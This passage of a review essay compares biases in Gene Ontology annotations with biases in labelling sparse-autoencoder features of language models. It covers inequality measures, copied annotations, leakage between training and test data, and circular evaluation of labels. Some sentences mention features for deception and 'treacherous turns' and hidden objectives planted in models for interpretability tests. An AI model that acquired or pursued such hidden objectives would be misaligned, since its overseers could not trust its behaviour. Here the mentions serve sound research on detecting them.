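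Familiar genes are also easier to work on. Laboratories already have tools for them, such as antibodies that stick to their proteins, and can interpret new results by comparing them with earlier ones. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reviews other proposed causes: scientists prefer to stay within their expertise, funders see unstudied proteins as a risk, and promotion depends on quick results. According to one study it cites, the choice of genes depends more on which ones were easy to experiment on in the 1980s and 1990s than on their importance in disease. When a large experiment turns up a little-known gene, researchers are less likely to mention it in the title or abstract than a well-known one.

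Funding can change this, at least for a single gene. Recorded information on the molecular function of *PARK7*, a gene that protects against Parkinson's disease, grew sixfold between 2013 and 2014. Phan and colleagues think this was probably because of a British research initiative on Parkinson's that began in January 2014 and included annotation as well as experiments.

### Counting annotations and weighing them

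Economists measure inequality of income with the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 if one person in a large population has all of it. Biologists apply it to genes by treating annotations as income. For *n* genes, where gene *i* has xᵢ annotations:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n × Σᵢ xᵢ)

The top of the fraction adds up the differences between all pairs of genes, counting each pair twice.

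This treats every annotation as equally valuable, although "protein binding" says much less about a gene than "tyrosine kinase activity". A term's information content corrects for that by measuring how rare the term is:

information in a term = log₂(1 / p)

Here p is the share of genes that carry the term. A term that half of all genes carry is worth 1 bit, and one that every gene carries is worth nothing. Adding up a gene's terms this way would count the same information repeatedly, because the upward rule gives the gene every more general term too. Phan and colleagues therefore credit each term only with what it adds to its parents:

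information about a gene = Σ log₂(1 / p(term, given its parents))

The sum covers all the gene's terms, and p is now the share of genes with a given term among those that carry its parents.

Suppose five genes are labelled with three terms: "protein binding", "catalytic activity" and its subtype "kinase activity". Four of the genes have the label "protein binding", which provides log₂(5/4), or 0.32 bits, of information. Two have "catalytic activity", which provides log₂(5/2), or 1.32 bits. One of those two also has "kinase activity", which adds log₂(2/1), or 1 bit.

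| Gene | Annotations | What they record | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | protein binding | 0.32 |
| B | 1 | protein binding | 0.32 |
| C | 2 | kinase activity, from two papers | 1.32 + 1 = 2.32 |
| D | 4 | protein binding, with three partners; catalytic activity | 0.32 + 1.32 = 1.64 |
| E | 12 | protein binding, with twelve partners | 0.32 |

The differences in annotation count add up to 50 across the ten pairs, or 100 when each pair counts twice. Dividing 100 by 2 × 5 × 20 = 200 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.5. Measured by information, the coefficient is 0.43 and the genes rank in a different order, with gene E tied for last even though it has 60% of the annotations.

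The result also depends on whether you include genes with no annotations. Adding five of them would raise the first figure from 0.5 to 0.75. Haynes and colleagues leave these genes out when they measure annotations, as do Phan and colleagues, so their figures understate the inequality across the whole genome.

### Human proteins from 2013 to 2022

Phan and colleagues took the Gene Ontology's December release for each of these years and kept only the annotations with experimental evidence. The Gini coefficients ranged from 0.4 to 0.65, depending on the aspect of function and on whether they counted annotations, distinct terms or bits. The coefficients changed little over the decade.

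Publications were spread even more unequally across proteins, with a Gini coefficient of 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. The researchers gave each publication one point and divided it among the proteins it mentioned, in proportion to the number of mentions. They left out more than 100 proteins, such as those that doctors routinely measure in blood tests, because papers often mention them without studying their function. The publication figures are higher than the annotation figures partly because they include proteins with no experimental annotations.

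A protein's points up to 2013 strongly predicted how many it would gain by 2022, with a rank correlation of 0.94. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated.)

Under molecular function, 36% of the annotated proteins had only the term "protein binding". That term provides 0.15 bits of information, which is what the formula gives for a term assigned to about 90% of proteins.

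Huntingtin, the protein that is altered in Huntington's disease, shows that many annotations can carry little information. It had 1,052 experimental annotations for molecular function, more than any other human protein. About 900 came from large-scale experiments, mostly recording "protein binding" with different partners, and together they carried 5 bits of information. Smaller experiments contributed more than 330 bits. That total must include the other two aspects of function, since no protein in the study had more than 185 bits for molecular function alone. The measure ignores the identity of the binding partners, which could still be useful to someone who studies the protein.

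Other results in the same study are evidence against a simple rich-get-richer effect. The number of publications on a protein up to 2013 barely predicted how much information it would gain by 2022 (the correlation was 0.11 for molecular function and 0.05 for biological process). Proteins that began with more information tended to gain less (−0.24 and −0.41, respectively). Among the 7,831 proteins that already had annotations by 2013, the Gini coefficient for information about molecular function fell from 0.59 to 0.51, and nearly half of those with only "protein binding" gained something more informative. The coefficient for all proteins did not fall, because newly annotated proteins kept being added with only "protein binding".

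Attention therefore seems to compound much more than recorded knowledge does. A tenth paper on the same function adds to a protein's publication count but gives curators no new term to record. Some well-known proteins may also have run out of suitable terms, which would make their gains look small. The median delay between a paper and its annotation was four years, so some recent work on popular proteins is probably not in the ontology yet.

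### Whether researchers follow the evidence

Haynes and colleagues looked further back and found that inequality had risen. Their Gini coefficient for human genes went from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, as the number of annotations grew from 32,259 to 185,276. They simulated several ways the new annotations could have spread across genes, and the actual growth looked most like the simulations in which genes with many early annotations received an increasing share. The rise in inequality is compatible with the later findings if most of it came before 2013. Inequality fell in some of the other twelve species they examined.

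They also tested whether research on a disease concentrates on the genes with the strongest molecular evidence. For 104 conditions, they combined gene activity data from more than 41,000 patients and ranked genes by how reliably their activity differed in the disease. These rankings had effectively no correlation (−0.003) with the number of publications linking each gene to each disease. The number of publications did correlate with the number of annotations the gene had, at 0.110.

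That second correlation is weak, though very unlikely to be chance, and the direction of causation is unclear. Researchers may choose genes because they have annotations, but publications also produce annotations. The lack of any relationship with gene activity is more striking. Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that there are other good reasons to study a gene. *BRCA1*, for example, matters in breast cancer for reasons that gene activity data may not reveal. But Haynes and colleagues also found no significant relationship with evidence from genetic variants.

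Their own experience shows that such neglect can lead researchers to miss promising drug targets. They had earlier used gene activity data to link *PTK7*, then a poorly understood gene, to a common form of lung cancer. A drug aimed at its protein shrank tumours in preclinical tests and had completed a first clinical trial by the time they wrote.

### Large experiments and shallow terms

Experiments that cover thousands of proteins at once might seem to be the cure, since they do not depend on anyone's favourites. Schnoes, Ream and colleagues (2013), in *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function*, examined what such experiments had contributed by December 2011. They sorted 76,137 articles by how many proteins each had helped to annotate:

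| Proteins per article | Share of articles | Share of proteins annotated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.09% | 16.56% |
| 2 to 9 | 42.32% | 37.11% |
| 10 to 99 | 3.51% | 21.19% |
| 100 or more | 0.14% | 25.13% |

The bottom row represents just 108 articles. Their influence matters because each large experiment can detect only a few kinds of function. The most common method among the 50 largest was to break cells into parts and identify the proteins in each part, which shows where a protein is but not what it does. Other experiments switched off genes in worms or flies and observed the effects, mostly on the animals' development. Only 5% of the terms from the largest articles concerned molecular function, compared with 22% to 26% for the rest.

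The terms were also less specific. One yeast study identified which proteins group into complexes and described how those complexes relate to networks in the cell. Curators took only one term from it, "protein binding", because most of its findings were outside the ontology's scope.

A shallow annotation is still better than none. Phan and colleagues found that, of the 6,800 human proteins first annotated experimentally for molecular function between 2013 and 2022, 43% got that annotation solely from large experiments.

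Schnoes and colleagues also noticed a flaw in measuring a term's information content by its rarity. If a large experiment attaches a term to thousands of proteins, the term becomes common and its information content falls, although its meaning has not changed. They therefore also counted the links between each term and the root. This measure is flawed too, since one term for transporting a sugar is 10 links deep and a similar one for transporting an amino acid is 14. By both measures, though, the molecular function and biological process terms from the largest articles were less specific.

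### Which features people choose to study

A language model can have far more features than a human has genes, so people can study only a tiny fraction of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They could not inspect every feature, so they searched for particular ones. Usually they wrote a prompt about a concept and checked which features fired most strongly. To exclude features for punctuation or syntax, they kept those that fired on several prompts about the concept but not on contrasting ones. They also examined the neighbours of features they had already found, and features with a large estimated effect on a particular answer.

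These searches turned up features for secrecy, flattery, biological weapons and "treacherous turns", in which someone cooperates until it is safe to betray. Such searches are a sensible way to show that these features exist, but Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring much more. They provide little evidence of how common the features are, and they favour concepts that a researcher can already put into a prompt. By contrast, when the researchers compared features with neurons, they used random samples of only 50 to 100 features.

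An SAE is more likely to learn a feature for a concept that is common in its training text, so some concepts are left out before anyone writes a prompt. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. They estimated that an SAE would need around a billion working features to learn one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

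*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analyses the largest public set of hand-labelled features. The set has 722 features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and comes from a project that traced circuits. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels are about whether nouns or verbs are singular or plural, and these thirteen cover 307 features, or 43% of the set. The models are unlikely to devote anything like that share of their features to grammatical number. The project's choice of what to study is a much more likely explanation.

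Researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and study, a habit that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about looking for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Attempts to explain arbitrary behaviour have been less successful.

Biology's loop would apply only partly to features. A well-known gene has tools that an obscure one lacks, whereas the same software can strengthen or switch off any feature. But readable results would still attract attention. Templeton and colleagues found that automatic labels made all their search methods much more effective. Features with clear labels turn up in searches, so people test them and write about them more than they do features with vague labels. Nobody appears to have followed a set of features over several years to see whether this happens.

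### When software labels every feature

When a language model automatically writes one label for every feature, the inequality in label counts disappears and the Gini coefficient is 0. The equivalent in biology is a large-scale experiment, which has similar limits. Labels based on activating text describe what a feature responds to but rarely what it contributes, much as experiments on separated cell parts show a protein's location but not its function. The wording of automatic labels may also be as shallow as that of annotations from large-scale experiments.

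In practice, coverage is incomplete. *Follow the Features* (2026), a study of how to choose training data, looked up its four most important features on Neuronpedia. One had no label, and three had no examples of activating text to check a label against. Four features are a small sample, but the study also cites the cost of generating labels as a barrier.

Where labels exist, many are poor. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, manually inspected 200 random features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B, whose SAE has about 262,000:

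| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the activating text | 155 | 77.5% |
| Coherent pattern, inaccurate label | 22 | 11% |
| Coherent pattern, accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |

Most of the failures in this sample occurred because the text had no pattern that a label could accurately describe. Good labels were more common among features with low numbers, which form the core of this nested (Matryoshka) SAE. A set with one label per feature can therefore have most of its useful labels in a small part of the feature list.

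There is also direct evidence that labels are too generic. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that fires on code in the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia's default label mentioned "coding syntax" and web development. The feature did not fire on a text that a language model wrote to fit that label, but it fired strongly on a text written from a label that named Dart and its libraries. *SAGE* (2025) gives a smaller example, a feature labelled as negative contractions with "n't" that fires on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't".

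He and colleagues went beyond examples by taking 2,000 features from Llama 3.1 8B and measuring how often features with very different directions had labels with very similar meanings. They compared labels from three sources:

| Source of the labels | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Neuronpedia's default in this study | 15.92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66% |
| A model trained to write labels that activate the feature | 3.74% |

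The differences between the rows suggest that much of the problem comes from using cheap labelling models. *FADE* (2025) also found that stronger models write better labels, and that many of Neuronpedia's labels for one widely used set of SAEs were inaccurate. Stronger models have not solved the problem, however. GPT-5 labelled one feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but He and colleagues found that it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

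Automatic labelling thus shifts much of the bias from which units get labels to how the labels are worded. Features for familiar, easily described things get precise labels, and many others get a vague phrase like "technical terms". This could be harder to notice than the bias in biology, where missing annotations show which genes have been neglected, because even a vague label can make a feature look as if it has already been explained.

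### Measuring inequality in a public label set

The information formula can show inequality between features that a count of labels misses. Suppose 10,000 features have one label each, but 9,000 of the labels are "technical terms" and the other 1,000 are all different. The Gini coefficient for label counts is 0. But the common label carries 0.15 bits of information and each unique label carries 13.3, so the Gini coefficient for information is 0.81.

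McCann uses a closely related measure for the 722 hand-labelled features. If N is the number of features and n is the number that share a given label, the average information per feature is:

log₂ N − Σ (n/N) × log₂ n, summed over all the different labels

If every feature had its own label, a label would carry an average of log₂ 722, or 9.50, bits of information. The actual average was 6.65 bits, because people used only 235 different labels. On average, someone who knows only a feature's label still has the equivalent of about seven features to choose from. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features and carries only 2.8 bits. The ten most common labels covered 38.9% of the features. McCann does not give a Gini coefficient for label use, but the published counts imply one of about 0.56.

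A shared vocabulary is meant to give many units the same term, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several layers, so a repeated label can be correct. Using a general label is a mistake when the evidence supports a specific one. The labellers did this in at least some cases here, since they themselves noted that certain "plural nouns" features fired mainly in algebra or in scientific writing.

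As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published comparable figures for a large set of machine-written labels. McCann expects them to be at least as repetitive as the human ones but leaves the test to others, and the 2,000 features that He and colleagues examined are the nearest thing to one. The data are available, because Neuronpedia offers its labels and activating examples for bulk download. A measurement could go as follows:

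1. **Group labels that mean the same thing.** "References to coffee" and "mentions of coffee" should count as one label. Otherwise, small differences in wording would look like information.
2. **Calculate the information in each label.** Report the average and the Gini coefficient across features, with unlabelled features both included and excluded.
3. **Count human attention separately.** This would include edits, votes and published experiments on each feature.
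4. **Compare the results with how much each feature matters to the model.** One measure is how far the model's output changes when someone switches the feature off.

Comparisons of releases over time should use term frequencies from a single release, as Phan and colleagues did by applying the December 2022 frequencies to every year. Otherwise, a label could gain or lose information just because the labelling model had started using some terms more or less often.

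The comparison should account for importance because features contribute very unequally. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested hundreds of SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 128,000 features each. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%. The features that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. A label set could therefore look good on average but be worst for the features the model uses most.

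## Circular evidence for labels

Evidence for a label is circular when it depends on the label itself or on the source the label came from. Circular evidence can make a wrong label look well supported, whereas neglect leaves genes and features with missing or vague labels.

Evidence for labels can become circular in three ways. A curator or a program may infer one annotation from another, which copies any error. Researchers may test a method on the database they used to build it. Or developers may train an AI model partly on a database, so that a later match between the two proves little. Biologists have measured the damage from the first two. The third is newer, and its effects are mostly inferred.

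### Copied annotations

Most proteins get their annotations from similar proteins. A program such as BLAST compares a new protein's sequence with those in a database, and a curator or another program copies terms from a close match. The copied terms are often wrong because proteins consist of separate parts called domains, and two proteins may share only one.

Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, describe such a case. Someone inferred from sequence similarity that certain proteins were the enzyme IMP dehydrogenase, and the error spread from one database to three others. Some of these proteins lacked the enzyme's main domain and shared only a secondary one with real IMP dehydrogenases.

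To estimate how common errors were in the Gene Ontology, Jones and colleagues added more. They paired each protein with a similar one and calculated what share of the second protein's terms the first also had. Then they replaced correct terms with wrong ones at known rates and recorded how fast the agreement fell. For annotations that curators had inferred from sequence similarity, agreement began at 0.305 and fell along a straight line with a slope of −0.282. Similar proteins can have different functions, so even perfect annotations would not agree completely. The researchers put the error-free level at about 0.442 and extended the line back to it:

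error rate = (0.442 − 0.305) / 0.282 ≈ 0.49

About half of these annotations were therefore wrong, compared with 13% to 18% of the other curated annotations. This estimate depends heavily on the estimated error-free level, and the method is strict because it counts a correct but overly general term as an error. The data date from March 2006, before the consortium's curators began to infer functions from whole family trees. Feuermann and colleagues estimated that the new annotations of human genes made this way were at least 90% reliable, so inferred annotations can be much more accurate than those in the 2006 data.

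*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) directly checked annotations for 37 well-understood enzyme families. It counted an annotation as wrong if, for example, the protein lacked an amino acid that the reaction requires. In Swiss-Prot, which is curated by hand, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In three databases that relied mainly on automatic annotation, average error rates for groups of related families ranged from about 5% to 63%.

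Errors had also become more common. In the one database that the researchers followed over time, almost none of the relevant sequences submitted in 1993 were misannotated, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. About 85% of the errors were too specific for the evidence, typically naming a particular reaction when the sequence supported only membership in a broader group. When the researchers later checked 111 of the errors, only three had been corrected.

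Laboratory tests of a less familiar group of enzymes gave a worse result. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tested 122 proteins that were supposed to carry out the same reaction. They inferred from the results and the proteins' sequences that at least 78% of the entries for that reaction were probably wrong. They studied only one reaction, so the figure is weak evidence about databases in general.

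Wrong labels are still a problem in protein databases. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026) found that when curators reviewed ten bacterial genomes, they changed the stated function of 13% of the proteins on average. Some of these changes filled a gap or made a vague name more precise, so the figure is not an error rate. The paper also mentions an enzyme that releases urea but was listed in almost every database as releasing ammonia, so checking several databases would have seemed to confirm the mistake. Such mistakes spread partly because programs often calculate a confidence score for an annotation but databases rarely store it, according to *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (2022). Later users then copy uncertain annotations as if they were established.

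People maintaining a concept library would be tempted to copy labels between models, because copying takes much less work than testing. Suppose a copied label is right 90% of the time when the original is right, and each new model gets its labels from the previous one. After five copies, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the initially correct labels would still be right. Copying directly from the first model each time would avoid this decline, but every mistake in the first model's labels could then appear in all the others. A search might return six models with a feature labelled "dishonesty" even though the only test ever done was one team's test of one feature.

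### Tests that overlap with training

Developers of a prediction method usually hide part of a database, train the method on the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden part. The test is fair only if the method cannot get the hidden answers from what it has already seen.

*Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction* (Bernett, Blumenthal and List, 2024) examined methods that predict whether two proteins interact from their sequences. Developers typically reported accuracies of 95% to 99%, which seemed too high for such a hard problem. Most of the individual proteins in the pairs used for testing also appeared in the training pairs, although the test pairs themselves were new.

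In one popular dataset, most proteins appeared almost only in interacting pairs or almost only in non-interacting ones. A method could therefore learn which proteins tend to get a "yes". About 86.5% of the test pairs contained a protein that gave the answer away like this. A method that answered those pairs from memory and guessed the rest would score:

86.5% + (13.5% / 2) = 93.25%

It would achieve this without learning anything about how proteins fit together. Bernett and colleagues confirmed this suspicion in two ways. First, they shuffled the interacting pairs in the training data so that the pairs no longer made biological sense, but kept each protein's number of partners about the same. Accuracy fell only slightly. Second, they split the proteins into two groups that were as dissimilar as possible, trained the methods on one group and tested them on the other. No method did better than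 chance.

Predictions of what a protein does have a similar weakness. de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, reviewed an AI model's predictions for 453 proteins of the bacterium *E. coli* whose functions were supposedly unknown:

| Verdict after human review | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in the protein database UniProt | 136 |
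| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 |
| Correct and not in UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Inconsistent with the evidence | 245 |

Of the 121 predictions that exactly matched UniProt's code for the reaction, 87% were already in the UniProt version that the training data came from. Scoring the model only on its agreement with UniProt would mostly have measured memorization.

Overlap is harder to notice when two databases have different names but draw on the same papers. *Gene Function Prediction from Functional Association Networks* recounts that Jesse Gillis and Paul Pavlidis examined Gene Ontology terms shared by pairs of interacting proteins and found that 13% of these annotations came from the same paper that had reported the interaction. Using the interactions to predict those terms is therefore partly circular.

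Tests of gene function prediction can also reward methods that reflect what is in the database rather than the underlying biology. *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks* (Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues, 2012) describes ranking genes by how many terms each one already had, then using this one list to predict every function. On many tasks, the list did as well as real prediction methods or better, because a gene with many known functions is a likely candidate for any function. The bias towards well-studied genes therefore makes weak methods look strong, and their predictions can direct still more attention to the same genes.

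### Databases that shape what they describe

In these cases the database affects a prediction or its test, but it can also affect the object under study if that object is an AI model. Aleksander and colleagues describe how the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, used the Gene Ontology to train rBio, a language model that answers questions about cells. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn high rewards. The Gene Ontology supplied some of the reward as a "soft verifier", so rBio learned to give answers consistent with established biology.

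This is a reasonable way to discourage invented facts, but it limits what rBio can later provide evidence for. If the ontology wrongly links a gene to DNA repair, training could reward rBio for repeating the mistake, and rBio's later agreement with the annotation would add no evidence for it. Similarly, finding a feature in rBio that matches the term "DNA repair" would not show that the term marks a natural division in biology, because training pushed the model towards the ontology's categories. This is an inference from the training method, and the size of the effect in rBio is unknown.

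Training a model on the database as text raises the same issue. *Gene-R1* (2025) turned records from the Gene Ontology and other databases into sentences and trained a language model on them before teaching it to describe sets of genes. Checking its descriptions against the Gene Ontology would partly test recall of its training data. The consortium does not currently accept AI predictions of function into the ontology because they are not precise enough. This policy also keeps errors in those predictions out of the training data for later models.

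A published concept library could shape language models too. Later models would probably be trained on it, and a developer might even use it to supply rewards. If the library distinguished "deception" from "role-play" in a particular way, later models might represent the two that way because they had learned the library's definitions. Models trained before the library was published would therefore be better evidence of whether the distinction arises naturally.

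### Protein models and the Gene Ontology

Researchers have labelled features in protein models, as well as single-cell models, with Gene Ontology terms. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ESM2, a model that learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. Many of the features were closely associated with Gene Ontology terms, from general to specific. The SAEs were trained without these terms, so the match looks like independent support for both the features and the ontology.

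A match between a model's feature and a database label may be less independent evidence than it looks. Most of the functions recorded in UniProt are computer inferences from sequence similarity, as de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues note, and a model like ESM2 can readily learn sequence similarity too. Suppose a family has 100 similar proteins. Biologists have tested one and found that it is a kinase, and software has copied the term to the other 99. A feature that detects the family's typical sequence will match the term "kinase activity" for all 100 proteins. If 40 of them actually do something else, the feature will still match the database perfectly but will be right about only 60.

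The agreement could therefore come partly from how the annotations and the model were made. This is an inference, not a finding of Gujral and colleagues. Their features would still be meaningful, because a feature for a protein family is real structure in the model, whatever the family does. To find out how much the features reveal about function, someone could repeat the comparison using only annotations from experiments on the proteins themselves. A stricter version would use proteins that do the same job but have dissimilar sequences.

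Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, automatically labelled the features of two single-cell models with Gene Ontology terms. These models take gene activity as input, not protein sequences, so the copying of annotations by sequence similarity is a less direct threat to their labels.

### Labels tested on their own examples

Automatic labelling of features in language models has a simpler version of the same fault. A labelling model usually reads the excerpts on which a feature fires most strongly. If researchers then test the label on similar excerpts, they check it only against the kind of text it was based on.

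Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 excerpts in a collection. The 200 strongest are all about bridges over rivers, so the labelling model writes "bridges". The other 800 are about bridging loans, dental bridges and diplomats who bring two sides together:

| Excerpts used to test the label | Share about river bridges |
|---|---|
| The 200 strongest | 100% |
| 200 picked at random from all 1,000 | about 20% |
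| The 800 weaker ones | 0% |

A test on the strongest excerpts makes the label look perfect, although the label covers only 20% of the excerpts that activate the feature. A label such as "things that connect two sides" would fit much better. The original label covers more if excerpts are weighted by strength. If the top 200 have an average strength of 8 and the other 800 an average of 2, the bridges account for 1,600 of the total of 3,200, which still leaves half of the feature's activity outside the label.

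The label also depends on the collection of text the excerpts come from. In a set of financial news stories, the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly might all be about loans, and the same feature would get the label "short-term lending". Two teams could each confirm their own label on their own text and never discover that they had labelled the same feature.

Evidence for a label can also be circular when the same language model writes the label and predicts activations from it to produce the simulation score. Suppose the model writes "formal tone" for a feature that fires on legal contracts. It may correctly predict activations on contracts because it associates the phrase with contracts both times. A human reader might instead expect the feature to fire on speeches or academic papers. The high score would then reflect the model's consistency with itself, and the label could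 mislead other readers.

### Readable features in untrained models

A label can even pass a test on new text without showing that the model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on several versions with random weights. One version had the model's original weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread.

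They used a Llama model to label 100 features from each SAE and tested the labels by "fuzzing", in which a language model reads excerpts with some words marked and judges from the label whether the right words are marked. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. They also included a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with a fresh set of random numbers as input to the trained model, so the input for "bridge" was different each time. Scores for the control were close to chance, which shows that the test can give low scores when there is nothing to find.

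A likely explanation is that a random network transforms its input consistently. The word "bridge" always enters as the same numbers, so it leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, which an SAE can pick up. A labelling model can then correctly write "the word 'bridge'", but this label describes something that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks can preserve this kind of structure and perhaps sharpen it, though they did not establish which effect explains the main result.

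Another measure did separate the models. For each feature, the researchers calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

spread = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token. A feature that fires only on "bridge" has a spread of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has a spread of 3 bits. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, but stayed low in the random models. A high spread does not prove that a feature is abstract, since the control also had one, but a label score and the spread together are more informative than either alone.

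The result has limits, since Heap and colleagues used one family of language models and one labelling model. The gap between trained and random versions was clearer in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores separated trained from random versions of a one-layer model. SAEs also found much more meaningful structure in models trained to play chess than in random ones. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average label score is not enough to show that the features reflect learned computation, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models. A library that accepted labels on that score alone could fill up with accurate descriptions of single words.

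### Ways to break the circle

Each kind of overlap calls for a different test, and the tests have weaknesses of their own.

The obvious remedy for testing labels on their own examples is to test them on held-out text. The excerpts should include weak and strong activations, and text on which the feature does not fire. Splitting one collection at random is not enough, as Bernett and colleagues showed for proteins. News stories get reprinted and text is copied between web pages, so the test set should come from different sources. Even careful splits can leak. Bernett and colleagues published a dataset designed to avoid leakage, but the *Addendum* (2026) for DataSAIL, a tool for splitting data, later reported that DataSAIL's own split reduced the remaining leakage score from 0.36 to 0.05.

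**Adversarial examples** are texts written to make a label fail. For the label "bridges", they could include a passage about a viaduct that never uses the word "bridge" and another about the card game. Such tests showed that the "coffee" feature fired on "coffin". Their weakness is that the person or model writing them has to imagine how the label might be wrong.

Testing labels with a second model can reveal those that work only for the model that wrote them. One model writes the label, and another, which has not seen the examples, uses it to predict the activations. If the score is much lower than when the first model makes the predictions, the label probably relies on associations specific to that model. But language models are trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. Aleksander and colleagues report that when the Gene Ontology's curators evaluated definitions written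 by a language model, some were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. A second language model might well have missed these errors, so people who know the subject should check at least a sample of labels.

**Interventions** produce evidence that was not in the original excerpts. The mildest kind changes the input. *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* starts with a cell that activates a feature and finds the most similar cell that does not. It then copies one gene's activity at a time from the second cell into the first and measures how much the feature weakens. This identifies the genes that drive the feature without consulting an ontology. For text, one could change "bridge" to "tunnel" and check whether the feature still activates.

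Steering goes further by changing the feature itself, but researchers' interpretation of the result can still be circular. Schuster strengthened one feature in several types of blood cell, and the model predicted changes in the activity of genes that the Gene Ontology links to ion balance and gas transport. The experiment therefore shows how the feature affects the model's output, but it does not independently test the ontology.

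A strong intervention can also produce an effect that the unit does not normally have. YciO, one of the proteins that de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues reviewed, had carried out its predicted reaction in a laboratory test. But it worked about 20,000 times more slowly than the enzyme known to carry out that reaction, and experiments in living cells indicated that YciO does not do so there. Similarly, a feature that makes a model lie only when strengthened far beyond its usual range may have little to do with the model's ordinary lies. Researchers should therefore look for the effect at strengths that occur naturally.

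Deliberately bad baselines show how well a bad method can score. Pavlidis and colleagues recommend thinking of ways to cheat at a prediction task and counting only improvements over the cheat. For labels, one baseline would be an SAE trained on a random network. Another would give each feature the label of a randomly chosen neighbour. If the swapped labels score almost as well as the real ones, the test does not distinguish related features.

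Choosing evidence by its origin also helps, and evidence codes can be used for this. *Multiple Genetic Interaction Experiments Provide Complementary Information Useful for Gene Function Prediction* (2012) describes a test that used only annotations from direct experiments. The researchers then checked by hand whether any annotations of the kind most closely related to their test data came from that data, and found three. Pavlidis and colleagues caution that leaving out automatic annotations does not fully solve the problem, because many manual annotations began as automatic ones that curators later chose to review.

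Tests with **known answers** don't need the database. Schuster generated artificial gene activity from hidden variables and checked whether SAE features recovered them. The features matched the variables that directly produced the data almost perfectly, but no individual feature represented the original variables further back. Nobody could have detected this failure in real cells, because nobody knows all the causes there. The hidden objectives that Wu and Che planted in language models served the same purpose. Such tests show whether a method can find something planted, though a planted objective may be simpler and easier to find than one that a model develops on its own.

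## What a missing label means

Tests like these can only check labels that exist. The Gene Ontology has no annotation for most gene-term pairs, and its users have to decide what a missing annotation means.

### Two ways to read a blank

Under the open-world assumption, a blank means only that nobody has recorded an answer. *FAIR data representation in times of eScience* gives the example of a description of an insect's head that doesn't mention cells, which doesn't imply that the head has none. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that isn't on record counts as false. That works for a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but not for biology, where researchers haven't done most of the possible experiments.

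The Gene Ontology follows the open-world assumption, but the tools used with it often treat a missing label as a "no". *Semantic Annotation of Mutable Data* points out that ordinary relational databases, which keep data in linked tables, are closed-world systems. If a biologist searches such a database for all genes without the term "DNA repair", it returns both the genes that play no part in repair and those that nobody has tested. Enrichment analysis has the same problem, because its formula counts every gene as either having the term or not.

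Missing labels also affect tests of prediction software. *Phylogenetic Profiling* explains that a prediction usually counts as a false positive if the database lacks it. A program is therefore penalized for correctly predicting a function that nobody has discovered yet.

Curators can use the "NOT" qualifier or the "no data" code instead of leaving a blank. *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024* counts a plant gene as "unknown" only if it has the "no data" code, which means someone looked for data and found none.

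### Genes that nobody has annotated

In *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era*, Ryan, Sahay and colleagues (2025) surveyed the Gene Ontology annotations of human genes as they stood in October 2024. They found 611 protein-coding genes, about 3% of the total, with no annotation at all, not even an automatic one. The gene for the signalling protein TGF-beta 1 had more than 1,000 terms. A Gene Ontology analysis will leave out any of the 611 genes that turn up in an experiment.

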